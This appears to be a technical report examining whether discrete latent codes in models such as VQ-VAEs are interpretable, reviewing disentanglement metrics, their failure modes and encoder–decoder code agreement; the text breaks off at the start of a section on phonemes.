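# Do discrete latent codes reveal the factors of a system? VQ-VAE codes, Boltzmann machine units and the evidence

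## Discrete latent variables and the case for reading them

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from data. When a doctor concludes from a fever and a rash that a child has measles, the disease is the latent variable. Some latent variables are continuous, like the severity of an illness. Others are discrete, meaning they take one of finitely many values, called codes. Machine-learning researchers have built many models that describe an image, a stretch of speech or a patient's condition with codes instead of real numbers, and a good number of these researchers have claimed that such descriptions are easier for people to read.

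In this report, reading a code means taking it as a sign of a factor or a state. A factor is a property that varies in the process that generated the data, such as the colour of an object in a picture. A state is the condition a system is in at one moment, such as the phoneme (the unit of speech sound) that someone is pronouncing. A person who sees code 12 and thinks "the speaker is saying an s" has read the code, even if the guess is wrong.

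### Autoencoders and Gaussian latent variables

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder maps an input, such as an image of 784 pixels, to a few latent variables, and the decoder maps them back to an image. Training adjusts both networks until the output resembles the input. Since the latent variables can hold much less information than the image, the encoder has to keep what is needed to reconstruct the image and drop the rest. Training doesn't specify what a latent variable should represent, so researchers have to look for any meaning by inspecting the variables afterwards.

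The variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds probabilities to this scheme. As Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, set it out, the model treats each input $x$ as the result of two steps: a draw of latent variables $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior, and then a draw of $x$ from a distribution $p(x|z)$ that the decoder computes. The usual prior is a standard Gaussian, in which every latent variable follows its own bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For each input the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ per latent variable, which together describe a small cloud $q(z|x)$ of plausible values. Training maximises

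$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The expectation is high when the decoder reconstructs the input well. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the encoder's distribution differs from the prior, and subtracting it penalizes that difference. The whole expression is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model gives to the input.

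Training uses gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each network weight affects this objective. Gradients are easy to compute for Gaussian variables because the latent variable can be written as $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random number from a standard bell curve, so $z$ varies smoothly with the encoder's output. When the code is chosen from a finite list, a tiny change in the encoder's output either leaves the code unchanged or switches it to another one, so every discrete model needs some way to train despite these jumps.

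The Gaussian prior also makes latent variables harder to interpret, because it is the same in every direction. Suppose a VAE stores an object's horizontal position in one latent variable and its vertical position in another. A second VAE could store the scaled sum and difference of the two positions and fit the data just as well, but neither of its variables would have a simple name. In *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*, Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023) prove that latent variables can rotate into one another in this way when the encoder gives them equal variances, which can happen when two factors affect the image about equally. The rotated model lacks disentanglement, which means having separate factors in separate latent variables. They offer this problem as a reason to prefer discrete variables.

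### Four discrete forms

The simplest discrete model gives each input one code. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) compares this to clustering, the sorting of data into groups, and continuous latent variables to dimensionality reduction. In Fortuin, Hüser and colleagues' *SOM-VAE* (2018), for example, each image of a handwritten digit receives one of 16 codes, and the decoder uses only that code when it reconstructs the image from the discrete description.

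A grid or sequence of codes holds far more than a single code. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the best-known model of this form, the VQ-VAE. Its encoder produces a vector for each cell of a grid, and the model then quantises each vector, replacing it with the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32 codes, each chosen from a codebook of 512 entries. Speech becomes a sequence of codes, at 25 per second in one experiment.

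A model can also use several separate variables, each with its own list of values. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, represent each digit image with 20 categorical variables that have ten values each. If training goes well, one variable might hold the slant of the digit and another the thickness of the stroke. The values may be unordered categories or numbers. Friede and colleagues space the categories of each variable evenly between 0 and 1, so the third category lies between the second and the fourth.

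Finally, a discrete code can be a row of binary units, each on or off. Jang and colleagues tried 200 of these as an alternative to their 20 categorical variables. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) consider a more natural case, educational testing, in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*. Each unit stands for a skill, so a student who has mastered fractions and decimals but not percentages is represented as 1, 1, 0. The restricted Boltzmann machine, an older kind of neural network, also describes its inputs with binary hidden units.

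### The argument and what it assumes

Van den Oord and colleagues, who invented the VQ-VAE, called discrete representations a natural fit for language, speech and reasoning of the kind "if it rains, I will use an umbrella". Interpretability was not prominent among their reasons for wanting discrete codes. According to Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, later papers introduced the claim that the codes are interpretable.

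The claim that discrete representations are easier to interpret predates the VQ-VAE. Jang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they are "often more interpretable" than continuous ones, citing only Chen, Duan and colleagues' *InfoGAN* (2016). InfoGAN is an image generator that takes random noise, a ten-way categorical variable and two continuous variables, and is rewarded in training for images from which a network can recover those variables. On handwritten digits, the ten categories lined up with the ten digits so well that, matched one to one, they classified images with 5% error. But the continuous variables were also easy to read (one rotated the digit, the other widened it), and when Chen and colleagues left out the reward, changing the ten-way variable had no clear meaning. The experiment is therefore evidence that the reward makes variables interpretable, and doesn't test whether discrete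 variables are more interpretable than continuous ones.

A better argument for discreteness has several premises, and each assumes something.

One argument for discrete codes is that a person can inspect a finite list in full. All 16 of the digit codes fit on one page, whereas with a real-valued variable one can only sample points along the range and may miss odd behaviour between them. Fortuin and colleagues add that people cope badly with high-dimensional spaces. Reading the codes assumes that the encoding preserved whatever the reader cares about. *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions* (2022), which makes the case for discrete codes in medicine, gives loss of information as the main worry. If patients with different risks are assigned the same code, inspecting the codes cannot separate them again.

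The next step is to name the codes. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) do this for a language model by collecting the places in a text where a code is active. If these cluster around "candle", "matches" and "lighters", they guess that the code has to do with fire. They think this is easier with codes than with ordinary neurons because a code is either on or off, while a neuron may carry information even when it is only faintly active. *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification* (2019) similarly names the values of a discrete variable by hand. One value went "mostly", but not always, with future and progressive tenses, another went with the past and perfect, and a third contained names of regions. Naming from examples assumes that the members of a code share a property, that people have a word for it, and that the examples inspected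 are typical of the rest.

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for naming discrete latent variables. They point out that data can typically determine a continuous latent variable only up to a stretching of its scale, so a value of 0.7 has no stable meaning and a cut-off at 0.5 shifts with the scale. For their own discrete model, they prove that, under stated conditions, the data determine everything except which latent variable has which label. This identifiability result applies to data that come from the kind of model they describe, and does not guarantee that an arbitrary autoencoder with discrete codes will find the same variables.

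It also matters how much naming there is to do. Naming K codes takes K judgements, which sounds cheap, and for a single code per input it is. The other forms reach far more descriptions of an input than they have names:

| Form | Example | Names to give | Possible descriptions of one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code per input | Fortuin and colleagues, digits | 16 | 16 |
| Grid of codes | van den Oord and colleagues, images | 512 | 2^9216 |
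| Row of categorical variables | Jang and colleagues, 20 variables of ten values | 200 | 10^20 |
| Row of binary units | Jang and colleagues, 200 units | 200 | 2^200 |

Naming each code once saves work only if the name stays correct whatever the neighbouring codes are. Van den Oord and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it may not, because the encoder and decoder can make a code's meaning depend on the codes before it. If the meaning depends on one preceding code, a codebook of 128 entries requires 16,384 judgements instead of 128.

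The case for reading discrete codes also assumes that many real systems have discrete states for the codes to match. Medical models often treat a disease as present or absent, and a speaker utters one phoneme after another. The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, circles in one of two lobes and switches between them at irregular times.

Whether a system's underlying factors are discrete is an empirical question, and psychologists have tests for it. Taxometric analysis asks whether a condition is a category or a position along a continuum. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* reports a continuum, in which case a cut-off for treatment has to come from criteria outside the diagnosis. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) reviewed taxometric studies of autism, ADHD and language disorders in *Categories or dimensions?* and describe the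 method as still little used in that field. *Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users* (2025) found that people's behaviour varied along a few continuous axes and did not fall into types. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) attached a small codebook to a video model and found that code frequencies shifted gradually between different kinds of action, with no sharp boundaries.

A discrete model can only return codes, so it returns them in all of these cases. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* describes this problem for statistical models that sort people into classes. Extra classes may reflect real groups, or they may just help several bell curves add up to an oddly shaped distribution, and researchers use the same fit statistics in both situations. A discrete variable can also miss real categories. In *Structured Disentangled Representations*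 (2018), one captured shoes, trousers and dresses but did worse on squares, ellipses and hearts, which often differed by only a few pixels.

The last premise concerns change over time. If a system has one of K codes at each moment, a K by K table of probabilities shows which code tends to come next. Fortuin and colleagues learn such a table together with their codes; for 64 codes it has 4,096 entries. The table fully describes how the system changes only if the next code depends only on the present one. A patient's code would have to include, for instance, how long the patient has been getting worse. The idea also doesn't carry over to grids of codes, such as those used for images. To model how the codes of an image go together, van den Oord and colleagues trained another neural network, which doesn't provide a table to read.

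### Five things that "interpretable" can mean

Even someone who accepts all the premises may be unsure what conclusion they are meant to support, because researchers who call codes interpretable can mean at least five different things.

They may mean *consistency*, which is when a code always marks the same thing. If code 12 marks an "s" sound in one recording and a slamming door in another, its name is unreliable.

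*Uniqueness* is the converse requirement, that each meaning have only one code. Van den Oord and colleagues matched 128 codes to 41 phonemes, so some phonemes must have had several codes if all the codes were in use. Eaton and colleagues list uniqueness, along with consistency and disentanglement, as a necessary trait of an interpretable model. That seems too strict for a reader who only translates codes into names, since two codes can share a name without harm, but uniqueness matters to someone who wants to find every code for fire in order to switch fire off.

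*Modularity* means that each latent variable, rather than each code, carries information about only one factor. If inputs differ in both colour and shape, a model that gives each input a single code recording both cannot be modular. Its codes, such as "red square" and "blue heart", will be consistent and easy to name, but their number multiplies with each added factor.

A fourth meaning is that codes match states that exist in the system. Codes can have clear, distinct meanings without matching such states. If we sort the days of a year into five temperature bands, each band has its own clear meaning, but a dividing line at 15 degrees doesn't correspond to any boundary in the weather.

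The fifth is that changing a code controls the output as we would expect from the code's name. Tamkin and colleagues propose using this to check names. For codes that seem to be about fire, they suggest activating the codes while the model writes and seeing whether the text becomes about fire. A name based only on examples rests on a correlation, and the rest of the network may respond to something that merely accompanies the named property. Chen and colleagues report that changing InfoGAN's categorical variable switched the digit "most of the time".

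The ease of naming a group proves little, as a comparison by Fortuin and colleagues shows. They sorted images of handwritten digits into 16 groups with k-means, an old method that assigns each image to the nearest of 16 centres. Purity, the share of images that carry the majority label of their group, was 0.690. In a group with that average purity, 69 of every hundred images might be fours and the other 31 a mix of nines, sevens and other digits. Anyone looking through a sample would call the group "four" with little hesitation, and the name would be wrong for almost a third of its members. A VQ-VAE with 16 codes did worse on the same images, at 0.538. InfoGAN's ten categories, with their 5% error, would have been no harder to name and far more trustworthy, but only a comparison with the true labels shows the difference.

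For any model with discrete latent variables, one has to check the codes against known factors or states to see which of the five claims they satisfy and how well, and then ask whether discreteness is responsible. The codes may be legible because of a reward like InfoGAN's, labels, or a designer who knew beforehand that there were ten digits, and a continuous model with the same help might have been just as easy to read. Friede and colleagues, who favour discrete variables, write that the reasons behind their benefits "remain unclear".

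## Measuring whether codes match factors

Researchers can check codes against factors only when they know the factors, so most of them test on images that a program drew from a list of settings. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, used four image collections with known factors. The simplest, Shapes3D, has 480,000 pictures of an object in a room, one for every combination of floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object shape, object size and camera angle. The researchers train the model on the pictures alone, then encode a sample of pictures and list each one's codes and true settings. Most scores use only this list and range from 0 to 1.

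### Purity and the two forms of NMI

Purity is the simplest score. If $n_{kj}$ of the $N$ inputs have code $k$ and label $j$, then

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_j n_{kj}.$$

Purity is the accuracy achieved by assigning each code's most common label to all its members. High purity supports the claim that codes are consistent.

Purity tends to rise with the number of codes, even if the extra codes are useless to a reader. A code with 60 fours and 40 nines contributes 60 correct labels. If it splits into one code with 55 fours and 10 nines and another with 5 fours and 30 nines, the two contribute 55 + 30 = 85. A split can never lower the total, because the majorities of the parts add up to at least the majority of the whole. With one code per input, purity is 1 even though the codes don't summarise the inputs at all. The lowest possible purity depends on the labels. If 90% of patients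 survive, a single code for all patients has a purity of 0.9.

Normalised mutual information, or NMI, is based on entropy. The entropy $H(s)=-\sum p\log_2 p$ of a factor $s$ measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is: 1 bit for a fair coin and 3.32 bits for ten equally common digits. The mutual information $I(s;z)=H(s)-H(s|z)$ is the average drop in that uncertainty once we know the latent variable $z$. Authors scale it in two ways:

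$$\text{clustering form: }\frac{2\,I(s;z)}{H(s)+H(z)}\qquad\qquad \text{factor form: }\frac{I(s;z)}{H(s)}$$

Scores from the factor form and the clustering form are not comparable. Suppose a model gives images of ten equally common digits 512 equally common codes, and every code contains only one digit. The factor form is 1, because the code determines the digit. The clustering form is 2 × 3.32 / (3.32 + 9) = 0.54, because the codes have an entropy of 9 bits and most of it is unrelated to the digit. The clustering form is therefore lower when a model uses many codes per label, while the factor form, like purity, reaches 1 when every input has its own code.

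Hsu and colleagues chose the factor form because it can be read directly as the proportion of a factor's entropy that the latent variable removes. It also avoids using the entropy of a continuous latent variable, which changes with the variable's scale and can be negative.

### Two factors and three ways to encode them

With several factors and several latent variables, the question is also where the information sits. Imagine images that are red or blue and show a square or a heart, with each colour and each shape equally likely and independent of the other. Three models encode them:

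- The merged model has a single latent variable with four codes, one for each combination of colour and shape.
- The separate model has two binary latent variables, one for colour and one for shape.
- The scrambled model has one binary variable for colour and another for the exclusive-or of the two factors, which is on for red hearts and blue squares and off otherwise.

All three keep all the information about the image. In the scrambled model, the second variable is on for red hearts and blue squares, which are equally common, so knowing only that it is on doesn't help us infer the colour or the shape. But if it is on and the first variable indicates red, the image must be a red heart.

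The mutual information gap, or MIG, compares latent variables for each factor. For factor $s_i$, let $z_\star$ be the latent variable with the most information about it and $z_\circ$ the runner-up. With $n_s$ factors,

$$\text{MIG}=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i}\frac{I(s_i;z_\star)-I(s_i;z_\circ)}{H(s_i)}.$$

A high MIG means that each factor sits mainly in one latent variable, a property called compactness. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of such metrics, that MIG doesn't directly measure modularity, since the variable with the most information about one factor may hold other factors too. The merged model has a MIG of 1 if we count the information in its missing second-best variable as zero. A model that stores an exact copy of every factor in a second latent variable has a MIG of 0, even though each variable carries only one factor.

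InfoMEC, which Hsu and colleagues introduced, gives modularity, explicitness and compactness a score each. Write $m_{ij}$ for the factor-form NMI between factor $i$ and latent variable $j$, and $n_z$ for the number of latent variables, leaving out any that never change. Modularity is

$$\text{InfoM}=\left(\frac{1}{n_z}\sum_{j}\frac{\max_i m_{ij}}{\sum_i m_{ij}}-\frac{1}{n_s}\right)\Big/\left(1-\frac{1}{n_s}\right).$$

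The fraction is the share of a latent variable's information that concerns its main factor. The rest of the formula rescales it so that a variable equally informative about every factor gets 0. Hsu and colleagues use a share because the gap between the top two factors doesn't reflect the others. A variable with NMI values of 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0 has the same gap as one with 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, but the first has a share of 0.67 and the second 0.40.

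InfoC, for compactness, is the same calculation with factors and latent variables exchanged. InfoE, for explicitness, comes from a linear predictor that receives all the latent variables at once. It is the proportion by which they reduce the predictor's error, measured as a log-loss for categorical factors, compared with a predictor that receives no information. Here are the scores for the three models, assuming that the predictor gets the four merged codes as four on/off indicators:

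| Model | MIG | InfoM | InfoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged: one variable with four codes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate: colour, shape | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scrambled: colour, exclusive-or | 0.5 | undefined | 0.5 |

With a modularity of 0, the merged model has many codes, but they aren't hard to name. A merged code for Shapes3D would need 480,000 values, while separate variables would need 57 in total.

InfoM is undefined for the scrambled model because its second variable has zero information about each factor, which makes the share zero divided by zero. In a finite sample, the zeros would be small chance values, so the share would also be due to chance. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) uses the exclusive-or to show that comparing variables in pairs misses information spread over several of them. Missing this information can also raise a score. If one latent variable holds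 the colour and the exclusive-or of two others also gives the colour, MIG counts only the first, so the duplicate does not lower the score. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (2021) points out more generally that MIG gives credit for some redundant information that should count as a sign of entanglement.

Modularity and compactness can also conflict. Hsu and colleagues gave each model twice as many latent variables as there were factors. If a model uses all of its variables and each encodes one factor, some factors must take up several variables, so the model is perfectly modular but not perfectly compact. Hsu and colleagues rank modularity first, explicitness second and compactness a distant third. Carbonneau and colleagues also consider compactness less important in practice. They give the example of an angle, which jumps from 360 degrees back to 0 when stored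 as a single number but changes smoothly when stored as a sine and a cosine.

### DCI and the choice of predictor

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness. It requires training a predictor for each factor, with all the latent variables as input. The evaluator then extracts from the predictor a number $R_{ij}$, the importance of latent variable $j$ for predicting factor $i$. For each latent variable, dividing by the column total gives shares $p_{ij}=R_{ij}/\sum_k R_{kj}$, and

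$$D_j = 1+\sum_i p_{ij}\log_{n_s}p_{ij}.$$

$D_j$ is 1 if the variable matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all factors. The disentanglement score is the average of the $D_j$, weighted by how much each variable matters overall. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's shares across latent variables, with $n_z$ as the base of the logarithm. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

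The importances depend on the predictor, so the same scrambled model can get very different disentanglement scores. A common choice is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero. It predicts colour from the first latent variable and finds nothing useful for shape. The first variable therefore matters only for colour, the second has no weight in the average, and disentanglement is 1. Only the poor prediction of shape reveals the problem. A forest of decision trees, each making two successive splits, can recover shape from both variables together. If it divides the importance for shape equally between them, disentanglement falls to 0.31.

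Carbonneau and colleagues got different scores from a random forest and a lasso when they encoded four angles as sines and cosines. This encoding is modular and keeps all the information, but isn't compact. The random forest gave 1.0 for modularity, 0.7 for compactness and 1.0 for explicitness, while the lasso gave 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6. The lasso's compactness score was probably so high because the cosine has no linear relation to the angle over a full circle, so only the sine gets any weight.

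The lasso also scored pure noise above 0.3 for both modularity and compactness. Its penalty sets some random weights to zero and leaves others, so a few isolated links appear to exist. With forests, the scores depend on the maximum depth of the trees. Hsu and colleagues varied this depth for three models and found the scores highly sensitive to it. They warn that disentanglement and completeness are easy to overestimate unless the evaluator chooses the depth that predicts the factors well. InfoM and InfoC avoid this choice because they don't use a predictor, but they measure variables only one at a time.

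### Counting instead of binning

To calculate the mutual information between a latent variable and a factor, we need to know how often each value of one occurs with each value of the other. If the latent variable is discrete, we can count these occurrences. In Hsu and colleagues' main experiments, each latent variable in their own model had ten values and no factor had more than 40, so a table of counts had at most 400 cells. With 10,000 images, the average count was at least 25 per cell.

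A continuous latent variable almost never takes the same value twice, so researchers usually divide its range into bins and count the images in each. The score then depends on the bins. Wide bins can hide information by grouping different factor values together. Narrow bins contain so few images that chance patterns look like information, and if every image has its own bin, the factor-form NMI is 1 even for noise, just as it is with one code per input. Carbonneau and colleagues also found that a little noise lowers these scores by pushing values into neighbouring bins. Hsu and colleagues tried different binning strategies on three continuous models and found that both InfoM and InfoC changed drastically.

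They therefore switched to an estimator that uses the distances between neighbouring data points, and its results barely depended on how many neighbours they included. They still needed an arbitrary cut-off for continuous variables, which they counted as unused if their range was below one twentieth of the largest. A discrete variable is unused if it never changes. Comparisons between discrete and continuous models thus involve two different estimators, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences.

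The advantage of counting also shrinks as the codebook grows. With 512 codes and 40 factor values, the table has 20,480 cells, about two for every image in a sample of 10,000, so chance patterns can again be mistaken for real ones.

### How far the scores agree

Hsu and colleagues ranked their models by both InfoMEC and DCI. The Spearman rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when both scores put models in the same order, was 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. The two sets of metrics therefore rank models in mostly the same order for modularity, but a claim about compactness may depend on the metric. For example, two continuous models trained to keep their latent variables independent scored higher than Hsu and colleagues' discrete autoencoder on InfoC but lower on DCI's completeness.

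Carbonneau and colleagues had found weaker agreement across a wider range of metrics. They trained a continuous VAE with 36 combinations of settings on each of two image collections and ranked the trained models by each metric. Many pairs of metrics agreed only weakly, and some ranked the models in roughly opposite orders, even when they were meant to measure the same property. The choice of metric could therefore change which model an engineer picked.

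High scores can also be wrong. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) compares metrics with a logical definition of modularity, using hand-built encodings. One encoding, labelled "misalignment", fails the definition but still scores 1.00 on MIG and on all three parts of DCI.

A model can also look modular because it has lost most of the factors. If only one of ten factors survives, and a single latent variable encodes it, that variable is informative about one factor and InfoM is 1. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that DCI can give a perfect disentanglement score with nine of ten factors missing, although in a more detailed experiment in the same paper the score falls as factors are lost. Whichever result holds for DCI, modularity needs to be reported with a measure of explicitness.

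Joshi and colleagues also built their encoders by hand, so that any odd score would come from the metric. When they mixed the factors linearly and increased the number of latent variables from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, the DCI disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, although the factors were just as mixed. Random numbers scored 0.83 on a popular correlation-based metric when there were half as many latent variables as samples. They recommend scoring a random encoder alongside the real one, which would expose such inflation. Their analysis leaves out discrete factors, so we don't yet know how far these results apply to colours and shapes.

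### Grids of codes

Modularity and compactness scores assume that a latent variable has the same role in every input. In a VQ-VAE for images, each latent variable is a cell of a grid, and its code describes whatever is in that part of the picture. The top-left cell may contain wall in one image and part of an object in the next. Changing the wall's colour alters the codes in many cells, and a single cell's code depends on the wall's colour, the object's size and the camera angle. This representation would score low on both modularity and compactness, even if every code in the codebook had a clear meaning such as "edge of something red".

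Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023), in *Disentanglement of Latent Representations via Causal Interventions*, connected the codes of a VQ-VAE in a causal graph. They concluded that DCI and similar metrics could not be used to compare their model with others, and left better measures for quantised latent spaces to future work. Instead, they tested whether the system could identify the one factor that differed between two images. It was right 94% of the time for pictures of cars and 90% for Shapes3D, but only 58% for small two-dimensional shapes. This test measures the whole system, including a network trained on labelled changes, so it is only indirect evidence about the codes.

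Others have changed the model so that the metrics apply. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Baykal, Kandemir and Unal, 2024) adds layers that turn the grid into a single row of latent variables before quantising them. Each variable can then describe the whole image, so DCI and InfoMEC can be used. Hsu and colleagues also flatten the image features first, so the VQ-VAE in their comparison has no grid. Good scores for these models are weak evidence about the spatial codes that most VQ-VAEs use.

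### Whether the decoder reads the code that the encoder wrote

The scores so far concern the encoder. Setting a code to get a particular output also requires the decoder to treat that code as the encoder does. Hayashi (2026), in *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, studied this for ordinary VAEs, whose continuous latent space people often divide into codes after training. One natural way to divide it is to group the points that the encoder produces, which gives the code each point is "written" as. Another is to decode each point and find the most similar of several prototype outputs, which gives the code it is "read" as. Agreement is the share of points for which the two codes match.

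Hayashi proves that agreement can be perfect or absent without any difference in the usual training statistics. Take a square latent space with three rows and three columns of cells, where the row is the written code and the column the read code. Model A places its three training images in the diagonal cells. Model B places them one column over, and its decoder has learned to produce the right images from there. Each entry below is the share of encoded points with that pair of codes:

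| Written code | A: read as 1 | A: read as 2 | A: read as 3 | B: read as 1 | B: read as 2 | B: read as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Both models reconstruct every image perfectly. They have the same evidence lower bound for each image, use every code equally often and generate the same distribution of images. The mutual information between written and read codes is also the same, because it doesn't depend on what the codes are called. But agreement, the sum of the diagonal, is 1 for A and 0 for B. Renaming the codes would fix model B, but renaming doesn't always work. Hayashi gives another pair of tables with equal code frequencies and equal mutual information, where agreement is 0 in one and 0.917 in the other, and no renaming turns one into the other.

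These are constructed cases, and the theorem doesn't imply that trained models are often this bad. In five VAEs trained on handwritten digits, with ten codes each, the code assigned by the encoder's grouping matched the code that the output resembled for an average of 77.0% of encoded test images. The average dropped to 52.5% for points drawn from the prior, which is where a VAE starts when it generates new images.

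Hayashi also derives a limit on this drop. If agreement is $a$ on encoded data and $b$ on points from the prior, then

$$a\log\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,p)\;\le\;\bar R,$$

where $\bar q$ is the overall distribution of encoded data, $p$ is the prior and $\bar R$, the rate, is the average Kullback–Leibler penalty from training. A small rate keeps $b$ close to $a$. But a model that stores a lot about its inputs has a large rate. The latent variables can carry at most $\log N$ of information about which of $N$ inputs they came from, so any rate beyond that reflects a mismatch between $\bar q$ and $p$. Once the mismatch exceeds $\log 2$, the formula cannot confine $b$ to an interval narrower than one half, which was Hayashi's threshold for a useful guarantee. Among 240 VAEs trained on four image collections, this ruled out 66 in advance, and none of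 the 66 obtained a guarantee.

A different bound limits how far agreement on encoded data can be from its value under exact inference, meaning with an ideal encoder for the same decoder. Hayashi tested it on probabilistic PCA, a linear model simple enough for exact calculation. With a trained neural encoder, the bound was tight enough in all 75 settings, where agreement ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. For most deep models the bound cannot be calculated, because it requires an upper limit on the probability that the model assigns to the data. Hayashi recommends recording the table of written and read codes with their original numbers, and measuring agreement on samples from the prior when no bound is tight enough.

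The result also depends on how one divides the latent space. Across the 240 VAEs, switching between four ways of assigning codes changed agreement by a median of 0.565 for the same trained model. A VQ-VAE avoids this form of the problem because its decoder receives the codebook entry that the encoder selected. The effect of that entry can still depend on its neighbours.

### The reader and the list of factors

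None of these scores involves a person. InfoE is 1 if a linear formula recovers each factor, even when the formula combines all 12 latent variables that Hsu and colleagues used for Shapes3D. Someone looking at the codes would find it hard to work out such a formula. Hsu and colleagues call their model's representation "highly interpretable" based on pictures where they changed one latent variable at a time. It would take an experiment with people to find out whether they can name the codes correctly or make better decisions with them.

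The scores also depend on which factors the designers list. In the example with coloured shapes, the exclusive-or is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is independent of colour. If the designers had listed colour and the exclusive-or as the factors, the scrambled model would have scored 1 on every measure and the separate model would have had the undefined modularity. We prefer colour and shape because we have words for them and use them.

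A real system can have more than one reasonable list of factors. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so latent variables for temperature and current would be enough to determine all four. A latent variable for voltage would also match a real property of the circuit. The appropriate list depends on what someone wants to do with the circuit, and Joshi and colleagues note that the representation alone doesn't determine which list to use.

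## VQ-VAE codes and the phonemes of speech

Speech is a favourable test for discrete codes because linguists already describe it with a finite list of units. English has about 40 phonemes, and alignment software can use a transcript to find when each one occurs in a recording. Researchers can therefore train a VQ-VAE on unlabelled speech, then check which phoneme the speaker was pronouncing when each code occurred.

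### How a VQ-VAE learns its codes

The encoder turns an input into one or more vectors. Let $z_e(x)$ be one of these vectors and $e_1,\dots,e_K$ the entries of the codebook, which are vectors of the same length. The code is the number of the nearest entry, and the decoder receives that entry in place of the encoder's vector:

$$k=\arg\min_j\|z_e(x)-e_j\|,\qquad z_q(x)=e_k.$$

Suppose the encoder outputs the point (1.5, 0.5) and the codebook has three entries:

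| Code | Codebook entry | Squared distance from (1.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | 2.25 + 6.25 = 8.5 |

Entry 2 is nearest, so the code is 2 and the decoder receives (2, 1). The decoder would also receive (2, 1) if the encoder had output (1.9, 1.2), so the difference between the two encoder outputs is lost.

Van den Oord and colleagues use the straight-through gradient to train the encoder despite the jumps between codes. They calculate how the reconstruction error would change if the decoder's input moved slightly, and apply the result to the encoder's output as if no quantisation had happened. If the gradient at (2, 1) is (3, 1), the error falls when both coordinates decrease. With a step size of 0.1, training pushes the encoder's output from (1.5, 0.5) towards (1.2, 0.4), which still has code 2. Another step of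 the same size leads to (0.9, 0.3), which is closer to entry 1, so the code changes.

The full loss, which training minimises, has three terms:

$$L=-\log p(x|z_q(x))+\|\mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)]-e_k\|^2+\beta\,\|z_e(x)-\mathrm{sg}[e_k]\|^2.$$

Training treats whatever is inside the stop-gradient operator sg as a constant. The reconstruction term trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. Since the copied gradient bypasses the codebook, the codebook needs its own loss, the middle term, which pulls the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. In the example, a step of 0.1 moves entry 2 from (2, 1) to (1.9, 0.9). The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the entry. Without it, the encoder's outputs could grow faster than the codebook entries move towards them. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0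 gave similar results. If the prior gives all $K$ codes the same probability, the Kullback–Leibler penalty of an ordinary VAE equals $\log K$ for every input, so the loss omits it.

None of the terms in the VQ-VAE's training loss involves phonemes. The model groups stretches of sound whose encoder outputs are close together, and training adjusts those outputs to improve reconstruction.

Entry 3 in the example shows a common problem. Only the chosen entry appears in the loss, so an entry far from all the encoder's outputs never moves and may remain unused. In *A Comparison of Discrete Latent Variable Models for Speech Representation Learning*, Zhou, Baevski and Auli (2020) added a penalty for uneven use of the codebook. Recent speech models still have unused codes. *UMelCodec* (2026) reports that its model used every entry in a codebook of 8,192 but only about 70% of one with 16,384. In *Say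 More with Less* (2025), use fell from 100% of 2,048 entries to 40% of 16,384. The size of a codebook is therefore only an upper limit on how many codes a reader has to name.

### The first test against phonemes

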